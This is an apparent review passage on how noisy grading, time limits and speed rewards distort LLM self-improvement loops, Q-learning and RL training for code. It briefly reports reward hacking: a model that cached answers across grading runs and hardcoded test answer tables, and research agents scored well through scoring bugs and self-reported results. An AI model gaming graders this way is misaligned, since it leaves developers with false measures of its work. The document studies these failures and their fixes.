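Language models now run similar searches on their own instructions and code. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models improve their own task instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang reused the same selection set for up to 20 rounds and measured true accuracy on 600 separate questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

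In a preregistered test, the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The table shows some of the results with 16 questions, including results for GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing prompts. All these runs used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B.

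| Method and starting point | Task | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, simple start | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, simple start | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, simple start | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Simple loop, good instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Simple loop, good instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

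Inflated scores did not always lead to worse choices. GEPA's true gain was about the same with 16, 64 or 256 questions, possibly because the smallest set left enough budget to try ten times as many programs. In the simple loop, by contrast, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's true gain on TREC was 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference to the true gain, but it brought the reported gain closer to the true one.

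A lucky instruction's inflated score becomes the bar for every later version, so a real improvement may lose to it. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. Once an instruction had won a place by its score, later replacements overstated their gains by 5.2 points with 16 questions, less than the 9.7 points theory predicts for a fresh test. This is consistent with lock-in. It is less clear whether lock-in does much harm. Few late rewrites were truly better, and drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where this was tested, with only three seeds. Drawing new questions also has a risk. If most changes are harmful, each round brings another chance to accept one, so accuracy can drift down even though every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

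Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help overall. One rule picked the best version on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. It scored 1.6 points lower than the simple loop, which is within the margin of error. Using a statistical significance test lowered the two models' TREC scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because the test rejected real improvements along with lucky ones.

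Measuring the true gain was easier. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions took a tenth of the resources the loop used and removed the average bias. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as many of the gains. Using the loop's own data to shrink each estimated gain also removed most of the average bias, but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

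The same problem affects agents that do machine learning research. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) introduces an agent for data science competitions that improves a population of programs for up to three days. Earlier agents got worse if they searched for too long, which researchers had attributed to overfitting. Those agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, so a program could get ahead through an easy split or, in some cases, a bug in the scoring code that gave it a perfect score.

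AIRA2 uses one fixed data split, hides the answers from the agent, scores every program externally, and chooses the final program on data that the search never used. The agent's average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without these measures, it stayed at about the 56th. Choosing the final program on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on unused data, so reusing data was not the main problem. AIRA2 concludes that inconsistent scoring was the main problem. But the experiment removed all the measures together, so it can't separate the damage caused by lucky splits from the damage caused by bugs or by agents reporting their own results.

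In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), research agents developed a program for the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved snapshots appeared to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to pick it, but it was 0.7 points worse on unseen seeds. The project then required a check on fresh seeds before accepting a snapshot.

### Maximization bias in Q-learning

Selection can also happen inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's long-run reward using the reward it just received plus the highest estimate among the next available actions. If those estimates contain noise, the highest is probably too high, for the same reason that the best score among ten checkpoints is.

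Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that if all m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the update overshoots by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) recounts. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With four actions, the overshoot is about 60% of the largest possible error. The inflated estimate then feeds into the updates for earlier situations, so the bias can spread backwards through a whole sequence of actions.

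Reward noise can also change which action looks best. Suppose going right ends the game with a reward of 0, and going left leads to a choice of ten actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After one try of each, the highest of the ten rewards is about +1.4 on average, so going left looks better although it is worse on average. In a similar example, *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) found that Q-learning often made this mistake early in training.

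Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates from separate experience. The first set picks the best next action and the second supplies its value, just as a fresh test scores a winning checkpoint. The result is unbiased when all actions are equally good, but otherwise tends to be too low because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action and the second values that action without bias. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several estimates of each action's value and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest, which allows some control over the direction of the bias. Separating the estimates is harder with neural networks. The widely used Double DQN picks actions with the current network and scores them with another network that the algorithm already keeps. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this only partly removes the bias.

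### Why a training update is different

RLVR normally takes no such maximum, because GRPO and REINFORCE use the rewards directly. The noise is also new in each grading, so later gradings can correct a lucky pass. Over many small updates, the useful part of the total change grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. With a hundred times as many updates, the random part is about a tenth as large relative to the useful part, provided that the model has not settled on an early result.

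Picking the best-scoring checkpoint means relying on a single noisy score. A checkpoint that scored 56% by luck keeps the record until another beats it, and nobody has a reason to score it again. Comparing more checkpoints makes the error larger. If all are equally good, the top score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high among ten checkpoints and 2.5 among a hundred. A long training run can therefore average out most of its uniform grading error and still end with a lucky choice among its saved checkpoints.

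## How time limits favour fast answers

Errors from a time limit fall mainly on slow answers, so they do not average out over a long training run. A busy machine may slow every program by the same factor, but only programs that already need most of the allowed time will fail as a result.

### The chance of finishing in time

Let t be a program's running time on a quiet machine, L the time limit, and S a random slowdown, the factor by which other work on the machine stretches the running time. A correct program passes if t × S stays under L, so

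chance of passing = P(t × S < L)

If an approach produces a correct program with probability q, and wrong programs always fail, its expected reward is q × P(t × S < L).

Suppose a task has a 10-second limit and the machine runs 1.5 times slower in one run out of five. A careful solution is always correct and normally needs 8 seconds. In a slow run it takes 12 seconds and hits the limit, so its average reward is 0.80. A shortcut, perhaps a rule of thumb in place of a full search, needs 1 second and is right 85% of the time. It takes only 1.5 seconds in a slow run, so its average reward is 0.85, and training favours it. With a 15-second limit, the careful solution always finishes and its average reward is 1.00, so training favours the careful solution instead.

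This reversal happens because the error rates are unequal, with a false negative rate of 20% for the careful solution and 0% for the shortcut. These rates depend on how busy the machine is. If only one run in ten were slow, the careful solution would earn 0.90 and score higher than the shortcut. The shortcut scores higher once more than 15% of runs are slow, so the same grader could favour the careful solution in a quiet week and the shortcut in a busy one.

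### Why the noise does not cancel

Machine noise can also make a program run faster than usual. The next table shows how often a correct program passes, assuming that its run times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of runs taking between 0.78 and 1.28 times the median time.

| Typical running time | 10-second limit | 15-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 100% |
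| 5 seconds | 99.7% | 100% |
| 8 seconds | 81% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 95% |
| 12 seconds | 23% | 81% |
| 15 seconds | 5% | 50% |

A pass earns a reward of 1 however much time is left. The 8-second program gets no extra reward when it happens to finish in 6 seconds, but it loses the whole reward when it needs 11. In the earlier example, the careful solution averages 8.8 seconds, which is under the limit, and still loses a fifth of its reward. Checking that typical answers finish in time is therefore not enough to rule out this bias.

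Timing noise can only help a program that normally runs over the limit. A 12-second program passes a 10-second limit 23% of the time, when the machine is unusually fast. These passes are false positives if the limit is a real requirement, and correct verdicts otherwise.

Without noise, a program under the time limit would gain no reward from getting faster. With noise, a faster program is less likely to exceed the limit, so cutting a program's running time from 8 seconds to 5 raises its average reward by 19 points. Raising the limit to 15 seconds shifts the problem to slower programs, so a 12-second program is then in the position the 8-second one was in before. A higher limit solves the problem only if few useful answers take that long.

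### How many answers run close to the limit

Probably few correct solutions to short programming exercises run close to the time limit. Chambon and colleagues timed correct human solutions to a public collection of competitive programming problems. On the original tests, 99% of the runs in their training set finished within 0.46 seconds, so even the slowest of these would have to run more than 20 times slower to exceed 10 seconds. On the larger tests they generated, 99% finished within 3.7 seconds, so a 2.7-fold slowdown would be enough.

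They also applied a range of time limits to the same programs, written by a seven-billion-parameter model that had been rewarded only for correctness in earlier training. The pass rate on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, fell as follows.

| Time limit | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 44.2% |
| 5 seconds | 43.6% |
| 2 seconds | 42.0% |
| 1 second | 40.1% |
| 0.1 seconds | 30.6% |

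A machine running at half speed has the same effect as halving the time limit. This would lower this model's score by 0.6 points with a 10-second limit and by 1.9 points with a 2-second limit. The risk is small for short tests with a generous limit, but it is greater for larger inputs, for limits of a second or two, and for agents, whose tests and tools can run for minutes.

The risk of a timeout also depends on the number of tests. As Chambon and colleagues point out, a program passes only if its slowest test finishes in time, so every test is another chance to fail. A program with 20 long tests, each with an independent 2% chance of timing out, finishes them all in time only 67% of the time. When the machine stays slow for the whole grading, the tests share the same slowdown and their number matters much less.

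### What evaluations show about resource limits

Memory and processor limits work like time limits, because a program that briefly exceeds them fails even if its answer is right. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The test involved no training. The same Claude model attempted the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended memory and processor allowance to no cap.

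| Setting | Attempts that infrastructure errors ended | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended resources | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources from the strictest setting removed almost two thirds of the errors but did not clearly improve the success rate. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, so the number of killed attempts can greatly overstate the number of false negatives.

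Above three times the resources, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory not only prevented crashes but also let the agent use approaches that tighter limits had ruled out. One task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing Python's large data science packages and, under the tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which fits within the limit. According to Anthropic, tight limits "inadvertently reward very efficient strategies", while generous limits reward agents that make good use of the extra resources.

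If a developer trained a model under the tight setting, only the lean approach would earn a reward on that task. This is a fairly safe inference from the evaluation. The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

The benchmark's maintainers have since changed its limits. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, pass rates rose most on tasks where earlier failures were due to outdated software, mismatched resources or unclear instructions. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a lot of headroom and then choosing a setting that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an 8-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, and there are fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

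Even so, Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A limit that gives one model plenty of time can cut off another that works longer. The same could happen within a single training run if the policy starts to write longer or slower answers than the ones the developer used to set the limit.

### How models respond to efficiency pressure in training

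*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) tested a related pressure in training, which comes from longer test inputs rather than busier machines. The experiments trained copies of the same model on competitive programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward. Each copy's reward used only tests with inputs below a certain length, and this cutoff varied between copies, from very short inputs up to the full set of tests. A brute-force program can pass the short tests but times out on the long ones.

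All the copies were then evaluated on LiveCodeBench with the full tests. The table shows a 32-billion-parameter model's failures on the benchmark's hard problems, averaged over three seeds.

| Tests used for the reward | Exceeded the time or memory limit | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to length 1,000 | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All inputs | 8.7% | 49.0% |

The stricter reward halved the slow failures, but wrong answers and crashes rose by 11.5 points. The pass rate for the whole benchmark barely changed, from 61.7% to 61.6%. On the hard problems alone, the two kinds of failure together rose from 54.8% to 57.7%, so the stricter reward may have lowered the pass rate there by up to three points, about as much as the results varied between seeds.

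The trade-off likely arises because efficient algorithms are harder to write correctly. It appeared only on problems near the limit of each model's ability. The larger model showed it only on hard problems, while a model with seven billion parameters already showed it on medium ones.

A model's pass rate can also stay stable while the set of problems it solves changes. Zheng and colleagues combined the weights of a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one in different proportions, including some that extrapolated past either model. About 24% of the hard problems were solvable at every proportion, 28% at none, and the remaining 47% at only some.

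The experiment supports one step in the example of the careful solution and the shortcut. It shows that a pass-or-fail reward, with no score for speed, is enough to move a model towards faster programs that are more often wrong. But the time pressure was deliberate and the same at every grading. The experiment included no random machine slowdowns, so it does not show how much machine noise it takes to change a model's approach.

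Zheng and colleagues also checked how many timeouts were false negatives by rerunning those programs with 100 times as long to finish. Depending on the training setup, 16–40% then passed every test. A language model judged the logic of those that still didn't finish. Overall, the study classed 5–32% of the original timeouts as containing a real bug and the rest as correct but slow. Most of the timeouts were therefore false negatives for a designer who wants any correct program.

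### When the limit is too loose

A time limit or test suite that is too lenient causes the opposite error. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues use the term "slow positives" for correct but inefficient programs that pass because the tests are not demanding enough to reveal their slowness. They built a system that writes larger and more varied tests, and used those tests to train several models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 20.1% of LiveCodeBench problems after this training, compared with 18.7% after training on the original tests.

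It is unclear how much of that gain came from catching slow programs, because the new tests also caught more wrong ones. In the most direct comparison of weak and strong tests, the problem was that the weak tests passed wrong programs. Nearly every answer soon earned the full reward, so the model had little difference in reward to learn from.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also tested the effect of training on problems with faulty tests. Adding problems with weak tests lowered performance, which the paper attributes to the model learning to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force solutions that would be too slow on large inputs. When the added problems instead had tests that could reject correct programs, the model stopped improving early, possibly because it abandoned correct algorithms. Both explanations are guesses, because the experiments didn't check whether the model's solutions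 had changed in these ways.

### Sparing slow but correct answers

Software developers had this problem before anyone trained language models on tests. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024), an eight-month study of the tests for SAP's HANA database, calls a test "timeout-flaky" if it sometimes fails only because it ran out of time. It cites earlier research at Microsoft and Mozilla, which found that developers commonly fix such tests by raising the time limit.

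Training time limits can depend on the problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets the limit at three times the running time of a reference solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. If the reference needs 8 seconds, the limit is 24, and the careful solution from the example is safe. If the reference needs 14 seconds, the 30-second cap allows a slowdown of only about 2.1 times. There is also less room for slowdown when the model's correct program is slower than the reference. A drawback of higher limits is that a program stuck in an endless loop occupies a processor for 30 seconds instead of 10.

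Running a program again after a timeout often takes less compute. In the example, the careful solution would fail only if both runs were slow, which happens 4% of the time if the slowdowns are independent. It would earn 0.96 on average and beat the shortcut with the same limit. The second run should come later or on another machine, because a machine that was overloaded a moment ago probably still is. *Code-A1* waits 60 seconds before each retry when its test machine fails to respond. However, a retry also helps programs that really are too slow. A 12-second program under the 10-second limit would pass 41% of the time instead of 23%.

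Developers can also exclude attempts that failed because of the infrastructure. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained to work as an agent, describes a system that logs the cause of every failure and discards attempts ruined by a container crash or file system error. If more than half of a GRPO group remains, the system fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts; otherwise it drops the group. It is better still to fix the machines. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, which described the timeouts on overloaded test machines, states that a more reliable setup cut the feedback error rate from about 16% to below 2%.

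Discarding every timeout would be a mistake, though. A program that needed 11 seconds and one that would have run for ever look the same when the grader stops them, and the second should score 0. If timeouts never counted, the model could avoid a penalty on a hard problem by writing a program that doesn't finish.

### Quick attempts reach the learner first

Speed can also help an answer when there is no time limit. In synchronous training, each update waits for the slowest attempt to finish, which can leave most processors idle. Many systems therefore train asynchronously, updating the model as soon as enough attempts have finished, and quick attempts finish first.

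If a model starts 256 attempts, half with a method that takes 10 seconds and half with one that takes 100, and the learner uses the first 128 to finish, nearly all of those will come from the quick method, even though the policy chose both equally often.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) ran into this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, where they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs for data science competitions. Their training loop starts more attempts than it needs and updates the model once a set number have finished. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. With ordinary training, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which was slower, scored 0.65.

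Early in training, a method can gain a growing lead by finishing first, just as it can by luck. Suppose the model uses a slow method in 10% of its attempts and a fast one in another 10%. The slow method works 95% of the time, the fast one works 85% of the time, and the methods used in the remaining attempts never work. If every attempt reaches the learner, the slow method's score rises about 15% faster than the fast one's. If only a quarter of the slow attempts reach the learner, the fast method's score rises three and a half times as fast as the slow one's, even though every grade is correct.

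The correction multiplies each update by the attempt's running time. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees each kind of attempt in proportion to the policy's probability of choosing it, divided by its duration. If two methods take 10 and 100 seconds and the policy is equally likely to choose either, the learner would receive ten quick attempts for every slow one. Weighting by duration gives both methods the same total weight, since 10 × 10 = 1 × 100. They also divide each update by the average running time in the batch to keep the updates from getting too large.

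Whether this correction is right depends on what happens to late attempts. The assumption holds if a fixed share of the processors works on each method all the time. But if every free processor starts a new attempt from the policy and the learner eventually uses all of them, it will receive as many slow attempts as quick ones. For example, a processor that alternates between 10-second and 100-second jobs finishes equal numbers of both. The only bias is then at the start, and weighting by duration would count the slow method ten times too heavily. If the system instead discards unfinished attempts, slow ones may be missing altogether, and weighting cannot correct for that.

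In the experiments, the correction made the best solutions 3.85% better on average than ordinary training did. In one comparison, the model found a slower method, gradient boosting, that scored 0.67 instead of 0.62. Running times still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attributed to good programs generally being fast.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* addresses the same bias by changing which attempts go into each update. Before training starts, the system generates several batches' worth of attempts so that long ones have time to finish. It then groups the waiting attempts by length and draws one from each group, so every batch includes the full range of lengths. Long attempts also risk being discarded, because the model may have changed several times by the time they finish and asynchronous systems often discard outdated data. Solar's system keeps an attempt if enough of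 it is recent and ignores only the outdated part. The report doesn't compare results with and without these measures, so it is unclear how much bias they removed.

### Telling wanted speed from accidental pressure

A developer could reply that favouring fast answers is fine. Slow programs waste money and make people wait, programming contests include a time limit in the problem, and any grader has to stop an endless loop at some point. Anthropic calls both lean and resource-heavy strategies "legitimate things to test".

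The reply works when someone chose the pressure for speed. In the example, though, training gives up 15 points of correctness to save 7 seconds, a trade-off that nobody chose and that applies only when more than 15% of runs are slow. *Code-A1* sets its 10-second limit "to prevent training bottlenecks", a reason unrelated to how fast the finished programs should be.

One way to find out why answers timed out is to rerun a sample of them on an idle machine with several times the time limit.

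| Result on the idle machine | What it means |
|---|---|
| Correct, within the original limit | The machine caused the failure, so the pressure is accidental |
| Correct, but over the original limit | Intended if the task sets that limit, and otherwise accidental |
| Wrong, or still not finished | The 0 was deserved, or no practical limit would have helped |

For programs in the middle row, the designer has to decide whether anyone would reject them in actual use. If no one would, the time limit exists only to make training more convenient, and it should be high enough for these programs to pass.

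A second check is to change something that should not matter, such as the number of programs sharing a machine, and grade the same answers again. If the time limit rewards speed only as intended, the ranking of approaches should stay about the same. If the careful solution beats the shortcut on a quiet machine but loses on a busy one, the ranking depends on how busy the machine is. For evaluations, Anthropic similarly recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the upper limit so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise.

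Falling running times during training do not prove that the time limit is favouring fast answers, since Yang and colleagues saw them even with the correction. A developer who wants fast programs can state the limit in the prompt, so that the model can take it into account from the start instead of learning about it only through failures that look the same as wrong answers.

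## What happens when measured speed is the reward

A pass-or-fail time limit can push a model towards speed that nobody asked for. When the developer does want fast programs and makes measured running time part of the reward, timer noise tends to weaken the push towards speed. The noise affects fast and slow programs alike and obscures the difference between them, so the model learns little about speed.

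A more accurate timer fixes that problem, but it doesn't help if the reward formula gives points to fast programs with wrong answers. Chambon and colleagues, most of them at Meta, dealt with both issues when they trained models to write faster solutions to programming contest problems.

### Why short tests cannot rank programs

Some timing errors grow with the running time, as when a busy processor slows everything by 10%. Others, such as a delay in starting the program, are about the same size however long the program runs, so they distort short tests the most.

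Suppose program A needs 80 milliseconds, program B needs 100, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. B then looks faster 39% of the time. If the faster-looking program gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, A averages 0.61 and B averages 0.39. Noise shrinks the gap in average reward from 1 to 0.22, the same loss of signal as with a correctness checker whose J is 0.22. On a larger input, where A needs 2 seconds and B needs 2.5, the same error would almost never change the order.

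The contest problems Chambon's team started from came with tests meant to check correctness. Correct human solutions finished these tests in 0.088 seconds on average, so a 50-millisecond error is more than half the typical runtime. One simulation used 35 such tests per problem to compare two programs, one 20% slower than the other, with fixed errors of around 100 milliseconds. Even the best possible pass-or-fail time limit identified the faster program only about 55% of the time. Counting which program was measured as faster on more tests was more reliable, because errors on separate tests partly cancel.

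According to Chambon and colleagues, PIE, a 2024 project that trained models on pairs of slower and faster C++ programs, found that raw timing could show a 1.91-fold speedup between two identical programs. PIE timed its programs in a simulated computer instead, which avoids the noise but takes more work to set up.

### Moving the timer off the training machines

Chambon's team measured the 41.2-point movement mentioned earlier by rerunning unchanged programs 425 times on training machines, across 23 problems. It is the average gap between a program's best and worst rank, on a scale from 0% for the fastest to 100% for the slowest. The standard deviation, about 11 points, better describes the error in a single grading.

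That is still a lot if the reward depends on a cutoff. A program that truly belongs at 25% would miss a top-30% cutoff about a third of the time, and one that belongs at 35% would make the cutoff just as often. With a standard deviation of 3 points, either mistake would happen about 5% of the time.

The team tried to correct the local times afterwards with formulas fitted to 36,660 pairs of local and isolated timings, but the formulas predicted the isolated times worse than guessing the average. They therefore sent every program to a separate group of machines that ran each one in isolation with a fixed share of resources.

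Isolation did not stop the service's speed from drifting as its load and software changed. This mattered because the team had timed the human solutions in advance. A straight-line fit between old and new timings included a fixed shift of 53 milliseconds, so without a correction, a new program as fast as a typical human solution would look much slower on a short test. Correcting the drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh measurements from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order. A single straight-line correction cannot change the order of the times themselves, so this figure probably compares places in the human ranking, which do change when all the new times shift together.

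### Larger tests

The team also built a new problem set, DMC-Optim, with inputs large enough to separate fast programs from slow ones. A language model wrote small programs that generate test inputs, and the team ran human solutions on those inputs to find the right outputs. It kept only tests on which enough of the solutions agreed. This added about 430,000 correctness tests and 353,000 larger speed tests before filtering.

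The extra correctness tests also mattered, because a speed reward is dangerous if wrong programs pass. On a sample of 257 problems, the average share of wrong human submissions that passed fell from 8.3% to 2.1%. The new tests also rejected about 10% of the submissions labelled correct. Some had real bugs, but others failed because a test was invalid or too slow. The team therefore removed the worst tests and dropped problems where too many correct solutions still failed.

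Some problems cannot produce a useful range of running times, however large the input, so the team kept a problem for speed training only if the middle half of its tests' average running times spanned at least 30% of the median. About 48% of problems met this condition with the new speed tests, compared with at most 3.8% for any of the original test sets. That left 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation.

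To check that this selection mattered, the team trained Qwen 2.5 7B separately on 1,000 selected problems and 1,000 rejected ones, with a reward based on speed ranking. After 5,000 steps, 16.1% of answers from the model trained on selected problems were correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions, compared with 9.1% for the model trained on rejected problems. With a reward for correctness alone, the figures were 9.3% and 8.3%, so the rejected problems were not simply bad training material. When all tests take about the same time, much of the speed ranking is noise.

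### Simply adding running time to the reward

Chambon and colleagues first tried a simple reward that gave correct programs more points the faster they ran. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 steps. Ranges cover two ways of converting seconds into points.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
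| Correctness and time, original tests | 43.2–44.9% | 18.0–18.9% | 8.3% |
| Correctness, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correctness and time, new speed tests | 42.5–43.1% | 21.2–21.7% | 10.9–11.1% |

On the original tests, rewarding speed made almost no difference. On the new ones, it raised the share of programs in the fastest half by about one point at most and lowered correctness by around four points. The team estimates that two single training runs have to differ by about two points on either measure before the difference is unlikely to be chance, so the loss of correctness is better established than the gain in speed.

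This reward gave wrong programs no credit for speed, so the loss needs another explanation. The reward may have favoured methods that are faster but more often wrong. Suppose a wrong program earns −1 and a correct one earns between 0 and 1 depending on its speed. A slow method that is right 90% of the time and gets 0.2 for speed averages 0.08. A fast method that is right 75% of the time and gets 0.8 for speed averages 0.35, so training favours it even with a perfect timer.

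### Checking correctness before speed

When a reward adds separate points for correctness and speed, a wrong program can still collect the speed points. If each is worth half a point, a program that immediately prints a fixed wrong answer always meets the speed target and scores 0.50. If the model's honest attempts are right 45% of the time and meet the speed target half the time, they average 0.475. The fixed answer scores higher, and a more accurate timer would not change that.

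The team compared several formulas on Qwen 2.5 7B, all using the same isolated timing and a ranking against human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward only if correct and in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Some reward if correct, more if also in the top 30% | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Some reward if correct, more the higher the rank | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
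| Separate points for correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With speed as the only goal, the model stopped producing correct programs. Separate points lowered correctness by more than ten percentage points compared with the best formula. Correctness fell much less for CWM 32B, a stronger model from Meta, which ended at 68.3% instead of 70.2%. In the example, a model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.60 on honest attempts, which beats the fixed answer, and this may explain the difference.

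### Ranking against human solutions

Some problems need far more computation than others, so the best formula compares each program's running time with those of stored human solutions to the same problem. It ranks the program's time on every test, averages the ranks, and gives the full reward if the program is correct and its average is in the top 30%. The team tried 17 ways of combining the times and found that averaging ranks gave the most stable scores. Rerunning a program changed its score by about 3 points, while the scores of strong and weak solutions differed by 47 points on average.

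A simple cutoff worked better than a reward that rises smoothly with rank. Chambon and colleagues believe coarse categories remove some of the timing noise before it reaches the update. Every small timing error changes a smooth reward a little, but changes a cutoff reward only for programs near the cutoff.

Their own results point to another cause, the strength of the incentive. They tried smooth rewards in which speed counted for less, so that every correct program earned between 0.5 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. This shrank the timing noise and the speed signal by the same factor, yet the share of programs in the fastest half fell from 24.3% to 21.4%. A cutoff provides a strong incentive because a correct but slow program earns no more than a wrong one.

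### Adapting GRPO to small differences in speed

With some of the speed rewards, 40–50% of groups early in training led to no update because every program got the same score. The team generated more programs per prompt so that scores within a group were more likely to differ, and used larger batches so that each timing error counted for less. Larger batches raised the share of programs in the fastest 30% by up to 60% in relative terms. The team also discarded programs that were more than 30 training steps old, partly because the timing service might have changed speed since then.

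They also stopped dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct, and tiny timing differences give four of them a reward of 1.00 and the other four 1.01. Standard GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four programs had failed. Without the division, the advantages are −0.005 and +0.005.

In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing GRPO with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other answers in the group as its baseline. For a group of eight, RLOO's advantage is 8/7 times the difference between an answer's reward and the group mean. RLOO therefore also avoids GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the two teams made nearly the same change.

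On 256 LeetCode problems, the model trained with RLOO solved 89.9% and the one trained with GRPO 87.5%, a gap of about six problems. The GRPO model scored higher on speed, 79.2 to 76.0. During training, GRPO's correctness declined after five to ten rounds, while RLOO's held up better. Feng and colleagues suggest that GRPO magnifies errors in the speed reward, but they report no error bars, and the gap in correctness is small enough to be partly luck.

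The comparison also provides little evidence about noisy clocks, because Feng's team measured speed by counting processor instructions instead of seconds. Instruction counts are much more repeatable, so the remaining errors recurred at every grading, and the model learned to exploit some of them. To get stable results, the grader ran each program several times and averaged the counts. The model began adding a cache that stored answers from one run to the next, so the later runs did almost no work. It also learned to write out tables of answers for the small inputs in the tests. Isolating the runs from one another would have defeated the cache, but preventing the use of answer tables requires better tests.

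### Results by model and threshold

The table compares three ways of training each model. The speed reward is the top-30% formula described above.

| Model and reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% | Correct and in the fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
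| Qwen 2.5 7B, speed reward | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, new tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, speed reward | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% | 8.5% |
| CWM 32B, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| CWM 32B, new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| CWM 32B, speed reward | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% | 9.8% |

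The gains in speed are far larger than the variation between runs. Correctness held up well compared with training on the original tests, but Qwen 2.5 32B lost 4.3 points compared with training on the new tests, which is the fairer comparison. A reward that gave correct but slow programs some credit kept the model's correctness at 59.3% and still put 37.6% of its programs in the fastest half. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the same work, reports a smaller rise for the 7B model, from 18.1% to 27.7% in what seems to be the same measure.

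On LiveCodeBench, the speed-trained models scored 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than those trained on the original tests. CWM 32B's drop was mostly on hard problems, where its solve rate fell from 29.8% to 25.8%. The evaluation had no time limit, so it did not penalize slow programs. But the speed-trained CWM's typical correct program was faster than the ordinary model's in 83% of comparisons.

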